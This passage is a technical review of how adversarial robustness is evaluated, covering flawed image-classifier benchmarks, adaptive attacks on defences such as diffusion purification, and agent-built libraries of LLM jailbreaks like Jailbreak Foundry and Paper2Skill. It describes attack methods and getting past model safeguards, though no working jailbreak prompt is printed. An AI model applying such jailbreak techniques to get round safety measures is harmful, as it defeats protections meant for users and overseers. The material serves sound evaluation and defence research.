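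DEEPSEC also averaged each defence's results over many attacks, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst case. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under a tenth, while another keeps 60% under all ten. The first has the better average, 81% against 60%, but anyone who uses the tenth attack can fool it on every image. DEEPSEC's average mixed different distances too, with half of the weight on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 45% on $\ell_2$ and 5% on $\ell_0$, so it measured accuracy against an attacker who picks a method at random. Other researchers had already found that the defence with the best average on CIFAR-10 was weaker than Mądry and colleagues' model.

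Another fault affected the comparison of attacks. LLC is a one-step attack that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC repeats the step many times. Against one defence, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC, although ILLC is much stronger. The platform had tested the defence only on images that fooled the undefended model. LLC produced 134 such images and ILLC produced 1,000, so LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. Counting LLC's other 866 images as failures would have lowered its rate to 5.2%.

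On MNIST, attacks did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should have been a warning on its own because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to recognise.

### The authors' reply and a later platform

Carlini had already raised the problem of replayed images in February 2019, in a discussion titled *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* on DEEPSEC's GitHub page. The repository's owner replied that the paper had limited its scope early on to attackers who know the original model but are unaware of any defence. The owner added that an attack designed for a particular defence depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove such an attack is the best possible. Users could also attack most of the defended models directly, the owner said, by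 loading a different model file.

In March, Carlini replied that the paper should then state this limit in its abstract and alongside every general conclusion. He wrote that a conference speaker had already quoted the paper to argue that existing defences worked against white-box attacks.

The reply is right that nobody can standardise an attacker's skill, and later benchmarks have had to work around this. But running an unchanged attack directly on a defended model takes no special skill, and according to the owner, DEEPSEC could run one against most defences.

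Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, built a new platform with 15 attacks and 16 models and tried to avoid DEEPSEC's faults. They used the original developers' code and trained weights for each defence instead of rewriting it. They ran white-box attacks directly on the defended models and adjusted the gradient when a defence hid it or made it random. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of attack steps or queries, instead of giving an average.

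Their results show that testing a defence on replayed images reveals little about its robustness. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The replayed images came from TRADES, an adversarially trained model. NES, the attack in the last column, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

| Model | Replayed BIM images | BIM run on the model itself | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
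| Undefended | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 70.2 | 48.3 | 65.5 |
| JPEG compression | 58.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Diverse ensemble of models | 71.4 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Random noise with averaged predictions | 60.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 |

The undefended model looks as robust as the adversarially trained one on replayed images, but a direct attack fools the undefended model every time. The random noise in the last row's defence makes NES's estimates useless, so that defence gets the best NES score in the table but only 23.5% under a direct attack.

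The ranking of defences can also depend on the perturbation budget. TRADES was more robust to white-box attacks than Mądry and colleagues' method at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but less robust at 0.15, so results at one budget aren't enough to determine which method is better.

Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defence, which left some scores too high. The diverse ensemble still had 12.2% accuracy after 20 steps of BIM, but Pintor and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 0% with 100 steps of PGD. Croce and colleagues add that a few scores in Dong and colleagues' study were higher than those in the defences' own papers. A platform with correct code and a sound design can therefore still use attacks that are too weak.

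### How RobustBench decides which models it can test

AutoAttack removes most of these settings. It runs APGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, then FAB, then a random search called Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the model.

Croce and colleagues give a reason for each of the three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes:

- **Defences with zero gradients.** Rounding the pixel values, for example, leaves gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. Attacks without gradients are weaker, and choosing a substitute gradient takes judgement.
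- **Defences with random components.** The model can classify the same image differently on each run, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
- **Defences that solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Computing a gradient through the whole procedure is very difficult or takes too much computation.

Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model with the RobustBench team. They can temporarily list their own AutoAttack result, but the team marks it as unverified. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They say they would lift the exclusions if someone found a reliable standard test for these defences.

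Random search had beaten the gradient-based attacks on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which met the rules but still got an inflated score. AutoAttack gave it a robust accuracy of 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack, the random-search attack, with 30 random starts instead of one, the score fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score to more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. However, a model that defeats both kinds of attack will not trigger the warning.

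The leaderboard appears to have stopped growing. Its main CIFAR-10 table had 63 models when Croce and colleagues described it in 2021, and the best had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The table has since grown to 98 models, but Bunzel dates all of them from 2018 to 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the code as last changed on 31 March of that year.

Researchers still use AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* described in September 2026 as RobustBench's standard tool. But if nobody adds new models to the leaderboard, published scores come from developers who test their own defences, and the field loses the independent check that made the leaderboard valuable.

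### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

The first two of RobustBench's exclusions concern common causes of gradient masking, and attackers have a standard remedy for each.

If part of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a simpler function on the backward pass. AdverTorch supports this technique, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged.

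If the defence is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws:

$$\nabla_x \bar{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f_r(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_r$ is the defended model with its $r$-th draw of random numbers. With a small $N$, the average can still point in a poor direction. A larger $N$ gives a better direction but takes more computation.

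An attacker designs an adaptive attack by studying the defence's code, working out which part makes ordinary attacks fail, and choosing a gradient and a loss that account for every part of the defence, including any detector that rejects suspicious images. This may take several tries, and there is no fixed procedure.

Developers often test their own defences badly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences that had appeared after *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* set out how to test them. According to Pintor and colleagues, all 13 were less robust than their developers had estimated. One was the diverse ensemble, which its developers had tested with only ten steps of PGD.

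Pintor and colleagues compared automatic and adapted attacks on seven defences. The adapted attacks used whatever changes each defence needed, such as BPDA, EOT, more steps or a different loss. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy on 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Defence | Original evaluation | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
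| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of altered images | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with an extra layer | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Classifier that rejects unusual inputs | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

For four of the seven defences, the better of the two automatic attacks did about as well as the adapted one. Using both losses clearly helps, because cross-entropy failed completely on defensive distillation, whose gradients round to zero, and DLR failed on most images protected by the detector.

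The automatic attacks fell well short on the other three defences. RobustBench's rules would exclude two, the random transformations and JPEG compression, and its warning system flagged the third, Xiao and colleagues' defence. This is good evidence that the rules identify defences that automatic attacks don't test reliably. It also means a high AutoAttack score for a defence that breaks the rules is very weak evidence that it is robust. Pintor and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have narrowed some of the gaps.

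### Automatic checks on a failed attack

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, but some signs of a failed attack are easy to measure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six checks.

| Check | Warning sign | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA or another substitute gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by an average of at least 10% at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
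| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | A stand-in and loss that cover the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on $\varepsilon$ | A different loss |

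For incomplete optimisation, let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the best loss the attack has reached by step $i$ of $n$. In this version, the attack tries to make the loss smaller. The check calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)}-\hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)}-\min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

If $D$ is at least 1%, the attack probably stopped too early. Suppose the best loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over the whole run, with 0.05 of that drop in the last ten steps. Then $D$ is 0.05/1.5, or 3.3%, and the tester should run more steps.

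Before starting the full attack, the tester checks a few images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either fault would make the attack pointless. Afterwards, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these faults explains why, the tester tries it without a limit on $\varepsilon$.

These checks would probably have caught some of the faults described above. DEEPSEC's replayed images are a clear case of transfer failure, and the ensemble's ten-step test is a case of incomplete optimisation. In Pintor and colleagues' experiments, the original evaluation of every defence in the table triggered at least one warning, while evaluations of an undefended model and an ordinary adversarially trained model triggered none.

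That is encouraging, but the researchers chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were wrong. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the checks would catch an unknown fault. Pintor and colleagues also ran three of the checks on only ten images. If a fault affects one image in ten, a random sample of ten misses it 35% of the time.

Some warnings may be false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more robust models, most of them from RobustBench. With no limit on $\varepsilon$, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But they didn't find a stronger attack against any of them. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255 of it, so the warning is a reason to try another loss but doesn't show that the score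 is wrong.

Software can keep the best image or add more steps, but the hardest part, changing the loss to suit a defence, is still manual. Pintor and colleagues say this is not easy to automate. They also warn that passing every check does not rule out a stronger attack.

### Faulty gradients in diffusion-based purification

The most instructive recent re-evaluations concern diffusion-based purification. This defence adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes. A diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images, then removes the noise in many small steps before an ordinary classifier sees the result. The noisy image is

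$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original image remains. A smaller $\alpha$ hides more of the attacker's changes but also more of the picture.

RobustBench excludes this defence because it is random. Testers also struggled to compute its gradient, because storing every step's calculations takes a huge amount of memory. BPDA avoids this problem but gives a poor gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG compression leaves an image almost unchanged, so treating it as if it did nothing works fairly well. A diffusion model makes larger changes, even to unattacked images.

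A better method is checkpointing. The software saves the image after each step, discards the other intermediate results and recomputes them when it needs the gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method with PGD, citing doubts about AutoAttack's reliability for such models. It reported that two well-known purification defences, DiffPure and GDMP, were weaker than their developers had claimed.

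Checkpointing should give the exact gradient, but *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports problems in all the earlier implementations. For example, a common library changes the number format of the time interval, and the rounding could make the repeated steps run at slightly different times from the original ones. Some defences also use the original image to guide the noise removal. The gradient through this guidance needs second derivatives, which deep-learning frameworks turn off by default. An attack with either fault runs without an error message and gives a plausible score. The check for unavailable gradients might also miss the fault, because the gradient is not zero.

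Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients, changed how they scored the defences and introduced a new attack. The table separates these changes as far as possible and gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a percentage. The corrected tests used 256 images.

| What changed | Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, with one purification per image | DiffPure | 62.11 | 48.05 |
| Gradients, with one purification per image | GDMP | 24.53 | 19.53 |
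| Gradients, with the worst of ten purifications | DiffPure | 22.66 | 10.16 |
| Gradients, with the worst of ten purifications | GDMP | 27.54 | 7.81 |
| Gradients and scoring | MimicDiffusion | 92.67 | 2.73 |
| Attack and limit on changes, with a majority vote | DiffPure | 39.45 | 3.13 |

The first four rows mainly show the effect of the gradients. DiffPure's 14-point drop with one purification is well beyond sampling error, even though the corrected attack took only ten steps, while some earlier attacks took up to 100. GDMP's five-point drop could be chance if both tests used 256 images. The next two rows compare DiffHammer before and after the correction, and both defences lost more than half of their measured robustness.

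The measured robustness of a random defence also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose the classifier gets an altered image wrong after 10% of purifications. The image counts as robust 90% of the time if it is purified once, but only 35% of the time if the classifier must be right after all ten of ten purifications, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A majority vote over the ten would almost always give the correct label. In a full test of DiffPure with corrected gradients, its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 17.19% under the worst-of-ten rule and 39.45% under a majority vote.

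These rules correspond to different attackers. Counting any failure makes sense for a spam filter, where a sender can submit the same image repeatedly, but it is too harsh for a system that accepts only one attempt. A paper that reports one purification per image therefore tests a different claim from one that reports the worst of ten.

MimicDiffusion's fall from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects both corrected gradients and the strict rule, this time applied over 128 purifications. A majority vote gave 25.78%, still 67 points below the original claim, so the broken gradients probably account for most of the drop. The defence relies entirely on the guidance that earlier gradient code had ignored.

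The last row of the table tests a different claim. The new attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It is limited by LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person, so it can change individual pixels by more than 8/255. The score of 3.13% shows that DiffPure fails against this kind of attacker, but it does not disprove a claim about $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. The corrected gradients undermine that claim.

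Correct code also proved more useful than specialised attacks. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) rightly criticised tests that run the purification only once and introduced an attack designed for purification defences, but Kassis and colleagues found that its gradient code was faulty too. With corrected gradients and a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 38.28% under DiffHammer and 39.45% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than AutoAttack.

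Developers have since started to use the new attack. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purification methods fell to 0% under it, while a new defence stayed substantially more robust. This test averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, compared with 128 in Kassis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. No outside group seems to have published a re-test. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) reports that some defended language models have also proved much weaker under a stronger attack.

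### Comparable scores and defences tuned to the test

Without a standard test, the choice of attack can determine which models look robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured the robustness of a large collection of image classifiers with its usual attacks and then with AutoAttack. Average robustness fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the correlation between the two resulting model rankings was only 0.64.

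Papers that report AutoAttack results do not always run the same test either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and used a quarter of the test images to save computation. The paper says this raised its scores by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench's. It tested all its models the same way, so comparisons between them are fair, but its scores are not directly comparable with those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

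Developers can tune a defence to a standard test because they know the test in advance. They can run AutoAttack after every change and keep whatever raises the score. Some of those changes will make the model more robust, but others will only make it harder for AutoAttack's four attacks to succeed. This can happen unintentionally, because selecting the highest score favours both kinds of change.

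*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that AutoAttack's variety of attacks makes an inflated score unlikely. This seems mostly right for ordinary adversarially trained models, since other attacks lowered the scores of the top three models on the 2021 leaderboard by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. Talluri cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences but does not say by how much. Talluri also credits DiffHammer to the wrong researchers, so the paper's second-hand figures need checking. The error can be much larger for an unusual design, as with Xiao and colleagues' defence, which lost another 11 points.

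Attacks can be tuned to a benchmark too. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers often test new attacks on the same two models, TRADES and one by Mądry and colleagues. On the Mądry model, the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. A new attack could gain that much by fitting one model's quirks and be no better on any other. This is one reason RobustBench distributes more than 80 models.

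Defences can also overfit to the threat model itself. Kassis and colleagues combined purification with an adversarially trained classifier, then reduced the combination's accuracy to 0.78% with a low-frequency attack. Adding more $\ell_\infty$ attacks to AutoAttack would not reveal this weakness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on their benchmark does not mean a model is safe in real use.

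RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. This is sensible because AutoAttack, a fixed test, quickly catches many weak defences and leaves experts more time for the rest. But this approach depends on outside experts volunteering, and they have little reason to attack the 60th model in a table.

Nobody seems to have measured how much developers have tuned their defences to AutoAttack. Researchers could run a newer attack on the saved models and compare how far it lowers the scores of defences from before and after AutoAttack's release in 2020. A clearly larger drop for the later defences would suggest tuning.

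## Rebuilding published attacks inside one harness

AutoAttack works as a standard test of image classifiers because its four attacks stay the same. New attacks on language models appear constantly, and a shared platform falls behind unless someone keeps adding them. Programmers usually do this by hand, weeks or months after an attack comes out. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. The agents had official code to consult for 22 of the attacks and only the paper for the other eight. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range of 3 to 96.

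### A library, a building process and a fixed evaluation

Jailbreak Foundry has three parts. The first is a library of about 2,000 lines that handles tasks common to most attacks, such as sending requests to a model, retrying after errors and logging results. It also defines the interface every attack must follow. The second is the process that turns a paper into a module for this interface. The third is an evaluation harness with fixed requests, target models and judge. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can change the judge without modifying any attack.

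The building process works like this:

1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and any official code, then writes a detailed plan of the method and its default settings.
2. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes a module from the plan and fixes it until it runs.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the module with the plan line by line, without running it, and the coder corrects any differences. This repeats until the auditor accepts the module or the rounds run out.
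4. The system runs the module under the paper's own conditions, as far as possible, and compares its attack success rate (ASR) with the published one.
5. If the new ASR is more than 10 points too low, another agent (Claude Code) gets one chance to repair the module. The system keeps the repaired version if its ASR is at least as high as before.

The auditor relies mainly on the plan, so it can accept a mistake in the plan as correct. For GTA, a complicated attack, a bad plan did much more damage than no plan. Its attack success rate was 100% with Fang and colleagues' original planner, 94% with no planner, and 46% when they used Kimi K2.5 as the planner instead.

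### What a mean deviation of 0.26 points hides

The rebuilt attacks had an ASR 0.26 points higher than the published ones on average, which sounds like almost perfect agreement. But deviations in opposite directions cancel out. If $\Delta_i$ is the new ASR minus the published one for attack $i$, the two averages are

$$\text{mean deviation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i,\qquad \text{mean absolute deviation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_i|$$

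For the 30 rebuilt attacks, Fang and colleagues report a mean deviation of +0.26 points, but positive and negative deviations cancel in this average. Two attacks that miss by +20 and −20 points, for example, have a mean deviation of 0 and a mean absolute deviation of 20. Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute deviation of 5.7 points and a range from −16 to +20. Three of the deviations in their table do not match the rates beside them. Recalculating the deviations from those rates gives the same mean but a mean absolute deviation of 5.9 points.

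By the same rates, 18 of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the published figure. Six missed by more than 10 points, four above the published figure and two below it. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. With 50 requests, the measured ASR of an attack whose true ASR is 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points, and the published figure has its own sampling error.

The repair rule also raises the average, because it applies only to results that are too low. Six attacks got the extra repair, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. This raised the mean over all 30 attacks by 1.7 points, from about −1.5. The four attacks that came out 13.5 to 20 points too high got no extra repair, although a large overshoot is equally a sign that the new module differs from the original. A fairer rule would require investigating large gaps in both directions.

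The choice of attacks also limits the result. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two common sets of harmful requests. They left out attacks that need a model's gradients, such as GCG, for which small token errors can change the ASR a great deal. Half of the 30 published rates were above 90%, so a module that implemented the method incorrectly but was still an effective attack could score close to the published rate.

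### Higher success and closer reproduction

For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared modules built from each attack's paper alone with modules built from the paper and the official code. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) as percentages. The third column is the final rate minus the reported gain.

| Attack | Published | Paper alone | Paper and official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
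| EquaCode | 87.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0 | 53.2 | 88.0 |
| GTA | 100.0 | 51.4 | 100.0 |

Using the official code raised the attack success rate for all five attacks, which Fang and colleagues count as a benefit. But for every attack except GTA, where the code was essential, the version built from the paper alone was closer to the published rate. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how far rebuilt attacks exceed their published rates, because the researchers chose some of the five for having exceeded those rates by the most.

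The same confusion affects the paper's test of the agents' roles. ReNeLLM, another of the attacks, has a published ASR of 58.9%. The full system got 72.4%, compared with 58% without the planner and 56% without the auditor. The paper describes these lower rates as a loss, but they are much closer to the published figure the system was supposed to reproduce.

A rebuilt attack can outperform the original because the agents improved it. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's 20-point gain partly to better retries after failed responses. The change may be useful, but it makes the module a poor substitute for the published attack.

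Most gaps cannot be traced to a particular part of the setup. The agents read the official code but did not run it, so the trial had no rerun to compare with the reimplementation. Providers may have changed their hosted target models since the original experiments, and GPT-4o replaced the human judges in three of the papers. Running the original code today with the same model and judge would separate these causes. Fang and colleagues did this for one attack on three requests, and both versions succeeded on the same two.

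They also checked four modules by hand against the official code, scoring each on eight criteria, such as its core steps, stopping rule and default settings. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. This is better evidence of a faithful copy than a matching ASR. ReNeLLM, whose ASR was 13.5 points too high, scored 13, and the main difference was one setting that the original varies at random and the new module keeps fixed. This check was impossible for the eight attacks without official code, where an unnoticed mistake is most likely.

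Even an exact reimplementation of an attack that reproduced its published attack success rate (ASR) would not show that the rate was valid, because the same judge would probably make the same scoring errors.

### Scoring the method apart from its success

*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilds published attacks without writing new code for each one. A language model extracts a structured description of the attack method, with links to the supporting passages, and fixed rules turn this description into a package of instructions and templates called a Skill. Another model then uses the Skill to write test messages, which shared software sends to the target.

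To score a package, they compare it with a list of core facts from the paper. Precision, $P$, measures how far the paper supports the package's claims, and recall, $R$, measures how much of the core facts the package keeps. The method-fidelity score combines them:

$$\mathrm{MFS}=100\times\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A package with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 72. Nearly everything in it is correct, but it omits two-fifths of the method. It might still run without errors and succeed often, so the ASR cannot replace this score.

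In their main comparison, 30 packages had an average fidelity score of 87.94 and an ASR of 87.5%, but 10% contained at least one severe error. Packages built without the structured description scored 69.03, and 23% contained at least one severe error. The researchers warn that the versions may not have had the same source text, models or budgets, so the structured description may not account for the whole difference. Language models also did the scoring, so the fidelity score depends on another automated judge.

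For six attacks, Wu and colleagues also compared the new ASRs with published ones.

| System | Attacks | Mean deviation | Mean absolute deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Foundry | 30 | +0.26 | 5.9 | −16 to +20 |
| Paper2Skill | 6 | −0.22 | 16.7 | −34 to +37.5 |

Paper2Skill has the slightly smaller mean deviation, although its typical error is almost three times as large. Wu and colleagues say that the close average hides large differences between methods. The average also depends on how they counted the roughly 10% of the 1,960 tests that had no clear verdict. The published comparison treats these as failed attacks, and excluding them would raise the pooled ASR from 76.0% to 84.6%.

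The largest overshoot was for an attack that reached an ASR of 65.5%, compared with a published 28%. Wu and colleagues warn that improving packages by looking only at ASR may move them away from the original method. They suggest keeping the first version and recording the reason for every change. Jailbreak Foundry's repair step would benefit from the same practice.

Building a Skill took about 33,000 tokens per paper, compared with 3.86 million for a Jailbreak Foundry module, though most of the Foundry tokens were cached and therefore cheaper. Paper2Skill then used 70,000 tokens to write each test case, so after about 55 cases its total exceeds the number needed to build a Foundry module. Foundry modules can also call language models when they run, so it remains unclear which system uses fewer tokens overall. Paper2Skill also writes all of the user's messages in advance, so it cannot faithfully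 reproduce attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

### The same kind of tool for reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning are also building common tools. In this field, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward, and an attack usually alters what the agent observes. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (June 2026) complain of custom code and inconsistent tests, much as the developers of image and language tools did. Their library has separate interfaces for agents, attacks, defences and measures of robustness. They used it to run 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 episodes for each combination.

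The main score is the agent's average reward over a range of perturbation budgets, divided by its reward without an attack or defence. In a simulated Moon landing, one agent scored 0.793 under FGSM. A defence that rounds the observations lowered the score to 0.547, and one that tries to detect and replace suspicious observations lowered it to −2.018, so each reduced it by more than the attack had. Researchers who test a defence only on images, or in one simulated environment, could easily miss this.

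The shared design also makes every test of a defence lenient, because RoAd-RL computes the attack against the agent alone and applies the defence afterwards. The attack therefore never takes the defence into account. Smoothing the observations over time raised another agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an attacker who knew about the smoothing might lower the score much more.

A default setting may explain another odd result, in which ten-step PGD did less damage to the first agent than one-step FGSM (0.848 against 0.793). RoAd-RL sets PGD's step size to $\varepsilon/10$. Without a random start, an observed value can reach the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If three of the ten go the other way, it ends up $0.4\varepsilon$ from where it started, while FGSM always moves it by the full $\varepsilon$. Running PGD with larger steps would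 test this explanation.

Before RoAd-RL, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had released *Robust Gymnasium*, a modular platform with more than 60 tasks, also arguing that the field had no standard benchmark. Mohan and colleagues do not cite that work.

### Less code, more toolkits

For the attacks with official code, Jailbreak Foundry replaced 22,714 lines with 9,549, a reduction of 58%, or 49% counting the shared library. The savings come mostly from sharing the code for loading data, calling models and logging. In three attacks that Fang and colleagues examined more closely, the code for the core method shrank by only 0% to 14%.

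They also report that shared code makes up 82.5% of the average module. This figure is less informative because it counts the whole library as part of every module, even the code that the module doesn't use. Adding code that no attack needs would therefore raise the percentage.

The larger benefit is that experiments can be repeated with new attacks. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge, so someone with a new attack could compare it with those 30 without rebuilding any of them. The results also show why testing a model with a handful of attacks is not enough. The attacks had an average success rate of only 9% against the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and half never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Testing with only a few of the failed attacks would have made the model look extremely robust.

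However, each attack ran with the settings from its own paper, and some used far more tokens than others. The results therefore compare models fairly under a given attack but are a poor ranking of the attacks. Fang and colleagues publish token counts next to the ASRs, which helps, but readers still cannot tell how an attack would perform with a different token budget.

The interface limits what researchers can add. Jailbreak Foundry handles only text, and its agents cannot change the shared library, so a programmer has to intervene when an attack does not fit. *AJAR* (2026) criticises several earlier toolkits for mostly hard-coding the order of an attack's steps, which makes it hard to test attacks that change their plan along the way. It proposes a new toolkit to address this.

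Many frameworks for attacking language models already exist. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list nine others and present their own, with 37 attacks. At least five of those attacks are also in Jailbreak Foundry, which appeared a month later. *AdversariaLLM* acknowledges that few researchers have adopted the earlier frameworks, but introduces another. If every group standardises on its own toolkit, results will remain hard to compare, and several toolkits will probably be abandoned, as many robustness tools have been.

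Because several toolkits include the same attacks, researchers could run each toolkit's version on one model to see how they differ, as AttackBench did for image classifiers. No one seems to have published such a comparison for jailbreaks, although AI agents could now do much of the work.

### Runnable attacks and misuse

A library of working jailbreaks is also useful to people who want harmful answers. Fang and colleagues say in their impact statement that the system may make known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. They call for responsible release but do not specify restrictions, and their code is public.

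Rebuilding 30 attacks in one harness adds less risk than it may seem to, because official code for most of them was already available. The added risk is greatest from the eight attacks that previously existed only as descriptions, and from people who could not have got the scattered code to run. The common interface also makes it easy for attackers to try every attack on a new model, but the model's developers can do the same to find and fix weaknesses before release.

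Withholding the modules would give limited protection, since agents built them using commercially available models, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. It could still deter people with little skill or patience. One compromise would be to publish the scores, settings and fidelity checks but share runnable code for the strongest attacks only with identified researchers. This would make the results harder for outsiders to check, which is a real loss for a project whose purpose is reproducibility.

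A paper or repository could also put the researchers at risk if it contains hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read it. Fang and colleagues recommend treating both as untrusted and inspecting repositories in an isolated environment.

### The case that standardisation is not the main obstacle

Beyer and colleagues want better evaluations, but they present the counterargument that machine learning has often advanced with poor benchmarks. Researchers have long criticised the usual scores for image generators as biased and out of line with human judgement, yet the generators improved enormously. Improvements in network design developed on one dataset have often carried over to others. This progress would be hard to explain if flawed measurements were a fundamental barrier.

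Small studies with their own code can also be enough when an effect is large. Beyer and colleagues cite work that used only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model could reach very high success rates. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 93% to 100%. That is enough to reject a claim that the model is safe against the attack, without a shared harness or 500 more requests. Requiring a large standard test would slow such work and prevent some university groups from doing it.

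Custom experiments can also find problems that a standard test does not cover. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for common frameworks in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, but concede that people, not automatic attacks, discovered some of the simplest ways around language models' safeguards. They also point to two problems that common software cannot solve: automatic attacks on language models are still weak, and researchers disagree about what counts as harm.

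Separate evaluations sometimes agree. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that two studies, with different sets of attacks and defences, both concluded that no single defence is best in every situation. Broad conclusions like this may not need a common platform.

This is a strong case for letting researchers write their own code. It also counts against a proposal by Schwinn and colleagues that reviewers should discourage attacks from outside established frameworks, because such a rule would penalise new attacks for not fitting an old interface.

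The comparison with the rest of machine learning is weaker because people can see when an image generator improves, whatever its benchmark score, but they can't see whether a defence is robust or only appears to be. Schwinn and colleagues note that most of the improvised defences of the past decade turned out to be flawed, often under standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. A routine shared test would have caught many of them sooner.

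Standardisation therefore matters more when the effect is small. Almost no difference in software could explain a drop in robust accuracy from 90% to 3%. But a 5-point advantage for a new attack is smaller than the average gap between the results of published jailbreaks and their rebuilt versions in Jailbreak Foundry, so comparing two papers that used separate code cannot establish it.
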